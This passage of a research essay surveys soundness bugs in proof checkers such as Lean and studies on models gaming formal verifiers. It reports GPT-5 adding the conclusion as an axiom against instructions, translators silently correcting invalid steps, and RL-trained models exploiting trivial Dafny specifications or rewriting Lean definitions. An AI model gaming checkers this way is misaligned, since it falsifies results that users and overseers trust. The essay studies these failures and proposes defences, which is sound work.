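- Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently, didn't have the bug. But a week-old version still accepted Kumar's file because of an unrelated bug of its own.

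Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so users with the latest version were protected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

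The developers kept looking for bugs, and Lean's release notes of 10 August list fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and for one possible soundness bug. Two of the five had affected users of comparator. One was the bug behind the Collatz file, and the other was in the handling of type levels. The release also added more checks to the kernel as a precaution.

People can search other proof assistants for bugs in the same way. Tristan Stérin used Claude to look for bugs in Rocq in 2026. The blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* from Machine Logic notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

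### Honest mistakes and deliberate searches

Before July, people had used Lean for years without stumbling on the bug behind the Collatz file, because ordinary Lean code can't trigger it. Lean's usual front end rejects the faulty definition, so someone has to bypass the front end and send the definition directly to the kernel. A mathematician is very unlikely to do that by mistake, but an AI system that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted might, even if nobody asked it to look for bugs.

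Reinforcement learning could encourage such a search if it rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof. Two people have bet on whether models will exploit Lean in this way. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one of them argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and he expects no exception for Lean. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers by looking for them. If a model came across some of them while trying to prove theorems, models may already have begun exploiting Lean in this way.

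The same concern applies to Vampire and Z3. Their developers mostly test them on existing problems and variations of them. A model that writes the formulas and receives a reward for "True" could drift towards rarely tested features, where bugs are more likely. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward.

Using several checkers protects less against a search like this than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose each of two independent checkers would accept one in 10,000 invalid proofs by accident. Both would then accept only about one in 100 million. But a system searching for a file that both accept needs to find only one, and Kumar's file showed that a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two programs. A second checker still makes the search harder, because the system must find a bug in each and a way to combine them. It helps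 most if its programmers haven't copied code from the first and its users install updates promptly.

Lean's developers now encourage more independent kernels. A public site called the Lean Kernel Arena runs kernels on difficult examples, including false proofs that one of them accepted in the past. For example, the kernel Nanoda once accepted the false proof in Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* but now rejects it, as does the official kernel.

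### Looking beyond the kernel

Some false proofs don't exploit a kernel bug and can be caught by a much simpler check. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, meaning every statement accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a very short false proof that Lean appeared to accept. The proof relied on a low-level text operation whose compiled version behaved differently from its logical definition. Trail of Bits found this mismatch while using GPT-5.6. The list of axioms showed a fourth entry, which meant that the proof depended on Lean's compiler being correct as well as its kernel. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

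Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, show why automatic evaluations need this audit. They tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, on university competition problems. Some of its "proofs" compiled and contained no visible placeholder for a missing proof, but still depended on the axiom that such placeholders use. The audit removed these:

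| Attempts per problem | False successes when the model wrote whole proofs | False successes with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang's result shows that a program that counts every compiled file as a success can overstate what a model has proved. They don't conclude that tree search caused the higher numbers.

Someone can add an unusual axiom to a proof without cheating. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute allows that someone might reasonably assume an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but he thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. An audit of the axioms also can't detect a real kernel bug, because the buggy kernel accepts the false statement without any extra axiom.

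Running the kernel in a separate process guards against programs in the proof file that interfere with the checker. It would have stopped the bug of 22 July but not the one behind the Collatz file. First-order provers are less exposed to this because their input is formulas rather than programs.

Simple proof formats make all of these defences easier. A first-order proof needs only a few kinds of step, so a checker for such proofs could omit nested inductive types and most of the other features that complicate Lean's kernel. More people could then write a checker from scratch, and each checker would have fewer places for bugs. Many people already use and test Lean's kernel, which is an advantage of exporting to Lean, but an exported first-order proof relies on kernel code it doesn't need.

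Whichever checker it uses, a system should store the proofs and record which program versions accepted them. If someone later finds a bug, the operators can run the corrected checker on the old proofs within hours. If they kept only the verdicts, they would have to search for every proof again.

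## Do models exploit formal checkers instead of reasoning correctly?

If a model writes both the argument and the formulas that the prover checks, it can get a bad argument accepted by writing formulas that make the proof succeed, even if the prover has no bugs.

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models had to beat a chess engine and hacked the game environment instead. They call the counterpart in logic *formalization gaming*, which is an unfaithful translation that makes a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not have. The definition depends only on the outcome, so even an accidental misreading counts if it makes the proof succeed.

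### Forms that a reviewer can recognize

Take the invalid version of the argument about Ada, in which draft 7 is a preprint but the rule that corresponding authors are members covers only papers. Any of these changes would still produce a proof:

| Form | Change to the formulas | Why the proof succeeds | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion added as a premise | Adds Member(ada) | The premise is the conclusion. | The proof uses a premise that matches no sentence in the text. |
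| Contradictory premises | Adds ¬Preprint(d) next to Preprint(d) | Everything follows from a contradiction. | The prover can also prove that Ada is not a member. |
| Weakened goal | Proves Paper(d) → Member(ada) | The rule gives this whether or not draft 7 is a paper. | The goal doesn't match the text's conclusion. |
| Shifted predicate | Writes Paper(d) for "draft 7 is a preprint" | "Paper" now includes preprints in one premise but not in the other. | Only a comparison with the English |

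The shifted predicate is the hardest form to notice, because the number of premises is right and the goal is correct. It is even harder to notice if the translator uses a vaguer name, such as Document, in both premises. It is also the form most likely to be accidental.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 under pressure

Kim and colleagues tested how often GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no logic questions. For each problem, the model wrote the premises as Lean axioms, the conclusion as a theorem, and a proof. If Lean reported an error, the model could try again, up to a total of three attempts. The researchers ran every problem three times in each of four conditions. The last two columns show the number of wrong "True" or "False" answers for which Lean had accepted a proof.

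| Condition | Instructions | FOLIO runs | GPT-5, wrong | DeepSeek-R1, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Choose "True", "False" or "Uncertain". | 609 | 21 | 20 |
| Directed | Prove a specified answer or report failure, with separate runs for "True" and "False". | 1,218 | 40 | 38 |
| Nudged | As in the directed condition, with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough and no example of reporting failure | 1,218 | 59 | 40 |
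| Two-stage | Translate first. Then, in a second call, write the proof without changing the translation. | 609 | 111 | 72 |

In the directed condition, at least half of the requested proofs should be impossible. On FOLIO, 131 of the 203 conclusions are labeled "False" or "Uncertain", so a perfect reasoner asked to prove every conclusion true would report failure 64.5% of the time. GPT-5 reported failure at a similar rate, 65.7% without the nudge and 61.7% with it, so it mostly did not force proofs that should be impossible.

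Many of the remaining errors did not come from the models. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, classified 124 wrong answers from the first three conditions and found that 95 used faithful translations. A valid proof from faithful premises can't establish a wrong answer, so in those cases either the puzzle was faulty or ambiguous, or the judge was mistaken. In the other 29 cases, the translation added commonsense knowledge 11 times and assumed the conclusion only twice.

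Kim and colleagues report no systematic gaming when a model does everything in one pass. But the nudge may have had some effect, since the judge labeled 17 of the 49 errors in the nudged condition unfaithful (35%), compared with 12 of the 75 in the free and directed conditions (16%).

### Separating the stages moved the problem

The two-stage results look quite different. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of its 909 second-stage runs, although the instructions forbade it. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the puzzles were faulty, and classified the other 105:

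| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Commonsense knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the text or common sense | 13 |
| A premise that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Something else | 4 |

GPT-5 seems to have added premises mainly when a proof without them failed. It added premises on 88 problems, and on 73 of those it did so in some runs but not in others. The runs with added premises took 2.06 attempts on average, and the others took 1.31.

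The design of the second stage probably contributed to the additions. Its instructions asked for complete code with a valid proof, and its only example showed a success, whereas one of the three examples in the free condition ended in "Uncertain". GPT-5 also wrote its translation before attempting the proof and couldn't correct it afterwards, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged the additions.

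DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second stage. It made its errors earlier, as in one FOLIO problem. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs a premise connecting medals won in a place with medals won at the games held there.

GPT-5 translated the premise as a claim about a place, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The judge missed the problem, as well as a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found six subtle errors it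 had missed.

GPT-5's final answer to the Olympics problem was "Uncertain" because it identified the added axiom as illegitimate. But Lean had accepted the proof, so a system that used only Lean's result would have recorded "True".

### What this means for first-order provers

Kim and colleagues used Lean, but their puzzles are first-order problems, and Vampire, like Lean, does not check whether its premises are true. Vampire would accept Member(ada) as an axiom and then prove Member(ada) from it.

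The main difference is that a first-order prover finds the proof itself and can't add premises during the proof. A system that translates an argument once and then runs Vampire therefore prevents what GPT-5 did in the second stage, but not what DeepSeek-R1 did in the first. Many systems, however, return to the model after a failure. MATP has the model translate the argument again, VeriCoT has it supply more premises, and Explanation-Refiner has it rewrite its explanation. Each gives the model another chance to change the premises, now with the information that the faithful version failed.

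Kim and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2025, and based their analysis of single-pass gaming on only 29 unfaithful errors. Their judge was also least reliable on the subtle mistranslations that matter most.

### Silent correction in newer models

Later studies have tested stronger models on a related problem, *silent correction*, in which a translator turns an invalid step into a true formula, so the mistake disappears. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and made an altered, usually invalid, copy of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover model tried to prove or refute the translations.

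In one example, a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5 was altered to give a value as 51 instead of 45. Kimina, a small model trained for translation, had made x a real number when translating the original step but made it a natural number when translating the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises became impossible to satisfy, which made the false step provable.

All four specialized translators often corrected mistakes silently, and the one that handled correct steps best generally did this most. The general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is training to produce correct Lean code. Such training may make a translator more likely to produce statements that have proofs.

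Feedback from Lean can have a similar effect even without training. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so its error rate was about eleven times as high on incorrect steps. In 12 cases, the student's error, such as a missing transpose, produced a statement that Lean couldn't compile. The system revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the error it should have reported.

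More capable models still do this, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty factorization. But these tests measure whether errors survive translation and, unlike Kim and colleagues' tests, don't pressure a model to prove something false.

### Training against the Dafny verifier

The evidence is more worrying when a checker's verdict is used as a training reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a formal specification. Dafny's verifier uses an SMT solver to prove that the program meets its specification. The first model received full reward when its program passed verification and partial reward when the program compiled but failed verification.

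Average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read the outputs for five tasks that the system had logged throughout training, and found two ways in which the model had avoided the intended work:

- Some specifications were trivial. One packing problem required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned zero.
- Some specifications contained the solution. One task asked for the remaining area of a farm and included a function that computed it, so the model called that function.

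Dafny's verdicts were correct in both cases because the programs met their specifications. The model hadn't written those specifications, so this was specification gaming rather than formalization gaming. In logic, the first case closely resembles weakening the goal, and the second closely resembles adding the conclusion as a premise.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful, not too revealing and not too easy. Rewards were much lower on these:

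| Training run | Model size | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7 billion parameters | Average reward, one attempt | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks | 7 billion | Average reward, one attempt | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, with feedback from Dafny | 30 billion | Tasks verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

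The thesis summarizes the last two runs as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the runs used different models, measures and numbers of attempts. The fall from 58.1% to 24.7% doesn't measure gaming, because the filter also removed easy tasks. Five logged tasks show that the model exploited bad specifications, but not how often it did so.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) measures this more clearly in a model trained to write Lean proofs. The share of proofs that passed jumped around the 80th training step. The checks confirmed that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, including helper definitions. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build verified software, describes how an agent can exploit such freedom by changing the meaning of "≤", which is another case of a shifted predicate. The agent can then prove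 any specification written with that symbol, whatever its program does.

The developers wrote a stricter check that inspected the whole file, then resumed training from step 80 with the new reward. They compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| | Passed the old checks | Also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the old reward | 97.6% | 27.9% |
| Model trained on the repaired reward | 68.6% | 48.7% |

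The repaired model scored far worse on the old checks but produced many more genuine proofs. About 29% of its proofs that passed the old checks still failed the stricter one, so the repair reduced exploitation of the checks but did not eliminate it.

### Rewarding reasons that are merely sufficient

A third experiment concerns a test that first-order checkers commonly use. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions based on access rules, such as whether to allow an action. A program could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision. In some runs, the reward measured only whether the facts the model cited were enough to settle the decision.

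The model learned to cite more facts. One explanation from late in training cited eight where three had been enough. The reward reached 0.940, while the true score, which also penalized irrelevant facts, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average.

Entailment has the same weakness, since adding premises never stops a conclusion from following. If a system rewards a model whenever its cited premises entail the next step, the model has an incentive to cite every available premise. The step then passes, but the citations no longer show why the model drew the conclusion. A developer could reduce this incentive by removing premises one at a time, rerunning the prover, and penalizing the model for each unnecessary one.

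### How acceptance can rise while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the rewards come from an automatic check. Let *p* be the share of answers that the checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*).

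At any moment in training, correctness falls if

*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*).

The right side is what the model gains from having more answers accepted, and the left side is what it loses when a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong.

Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. In the next training step, *p* rises by one percentage point and *q* by two. The gain is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points and the loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so correctness falls by about 0.2 points. Had *q* risen by only one point, the loss would have been 0.5 points and correctness would have risen. If ten steps like the first follow one another, the figures are:

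| | Start | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50% | 51% | 60% |
| Wrong, out of those accepted | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| Correct, out of all answers | 40% | 39.8% | 36% |

Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady progress.

Moya and colleagues give two reasons why *q* may grow. First, accepted errors also earn reward, so training reinforces them more strongly as the model produces more of them. Second, changes that lead the model to produce correct answers instead of rejected ones may increase accepted errors even more. For example, a habit of writing formulas that compile helps with both faithful and unfaithful translations.

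In one set of simulations, the trend in correctness depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10%, it kept rising until the simulation ended.

They also prove that no program can detect the problem from the training record alone. The record contains the questions, the model's answers and the checker's verdicts, and it would look the same whether every accepted answer was right or some were wrong. Detecting the errors takes outside information, such as a person's judgement of whether a formula matches the English.

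Researchers trained a very small language model with a checker that tested only the last two digits of each answer. Every question included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the training accordingly, 95.2% of answers were correct. They had designed the task to be exploitable and had first taught the model to make these errors, so the experiment shows that a model can exploit a checker, but not how often this happens.

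The assumption that a checker accepts every correct answer is also unrealistic for logic, where bad translations cause checkers to reject many good arguments. These wrongful rejections create other ways for the acceptance rate to change without a matching change in correctness. For instance, it might rise just because the model has learned to write sentences that are easier to translate.

### Do these findings conflict?

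Prompted models mostly declined to force a proof, while models trained against a checker found gaps in it. Both findings can be true because a prompted model gains nothing from a "True" verdict and is not penalised for reporting failure, whereas training can make a rewarded behaviour common even if it is rare at first. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the starting rate is low, since only 2% to 6% of the models' definite answers in the free condition were wrong. In the two-stage condition, however, about 30% of GPT-5's definite answers on FOLIO were wrong. The simulations are too simple to support predictions from these rates.

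The studies also differ in who wrote the formal statement. The models that Kim and colleagues tested wrote their own premises but were not trained on the checker's verdict. The models in the Dafny and LongCat experiments were trained on the verdict but were given the formal statement. A model that writes its own statement and is trained on the verdict has more freedom to exploit the checker. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for trivial ones such as "ensures true", because a trivial specification that passes could otherwise earn more than a serious attempt that fails.

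The most informative experiment would train a model to translate arguments into first-order logic, reward it according to the prover's verdicts, and have people check a random sample of its translations throughout training. If the share of faithful translations held steady while the reward rose, the worry that training teaches models to game the prover would look exaggerated. For prompted models, a useful test would repeat the conditions of Kim and colleagues with current models and human judges. Frequent forced proofs would overturn the reassuring evidence about prompted models. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, yet it usually reported failure when it couldn't find a proof, which is one reason not to assume that such training makes a model game every checker.

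### Defences and their gaps

One defence is to freeze the premises before anyone attempts a proof. In the two-stage experiment, only an instruction protected them, and GPT-5 did not follow it. Software can enforce the rule instead. *Vero* restores every declaration outside the agent's own sections before grading. The system in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with a frozen copy, in an environment that the agents can't access. The researchers still have to check the frozen copy for loopholes themselves. Freezing the premises also keeps any unintentional errors in them. GPT-5's accuracy on FOLIO was 85% in the free condition and 70% in the two-stage condition.

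Comparing the translation before and after the proof takes little compute and worked well for detecting changes between the two. A simple program found GPT-5's 107 additions, and the judge considered only two of the 105 that it classified to be faithful. The comparison found almost nothing wrong with DeepSeek-R1 because that model's mistranslations were already present before the proof.

Trying to prove both the claim and its negation can expose distorted translations as well as contradictory premises. If a model writes new premises for each attempt and both proofs succeed, it has probably distorted at least one translation to fit the answer. But the test misses errors that make only one of the two provable. When "preprint" is translated as Paper, a prover can show that Ada is a member but not that she isn't, which is the same result a valid argument would give. Cornish and colleagues describe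 a further limit with an imaginary translator that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. It would pass their test perfectly while discarding the content of every step.

Comparing the list of premises used in a proof with the text exposes a conclusion that was added as a premise. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) sets a good example by naming each extra assumption behind its Lean proofs and describing the informal statement each one stands for. Vero's grader rejected 368 results after a similar check, mostly because the proofs relied on compiled code, which Lean allows but its kernel doesn't check.

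Other checks look for premises that can never all be true. The audit in *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which proves statements about games, flagged all six theorems that held only because their premises were impossible or there was no starting position, but it detected none of the errors that the researchers had planted in the games' rules. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses a broader search, in which one panel of language models looks for trivial ways to satisfy each formal statement. Another panel compares the original problem with a back-translation, without seeing the Lean code.

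A translator that is separate from the reasoner can't favour the reasoner's conclusion if it doesn't know what that conclusion is. Kim and colleagues didn't test this fully, since the same model handled both stages and saw the original text each time. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) used separate agents to formalize the eligibility rules of clinical trials. One wrote a specification, and the other was supposed to write a program from its own reading of the rules. In one case, the second agent's program just called the first agent's specification, so the two agreed automatically. An audit of the code's structure found this case, the only one of its kind in four configurations.

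Separate translators are more likely to choose different names for the same thing, though fixing a shared vocabulary first would help. Using separate translators also does not correct the bias of a translator whose own training favours provable statements.

Developers can also test a checker before using it to train a model. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, automatically generated wrong answers and ran them through deliberately faulty checkers. In 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic, a simple search needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that passed. The equivalent test for a first-order checker would use invalid arguments that are easy to mistranslate, for example by translating "paper" as "preprint".

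During training, people need to audit a random sample of the arguments that pass. If 5% of accepted translations are unfaithful, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. Both figures assume the auditors recognize every unfaithful translation they see, so auditors should read the formula next to the original sentence and know what each predicate is supposed to mean.
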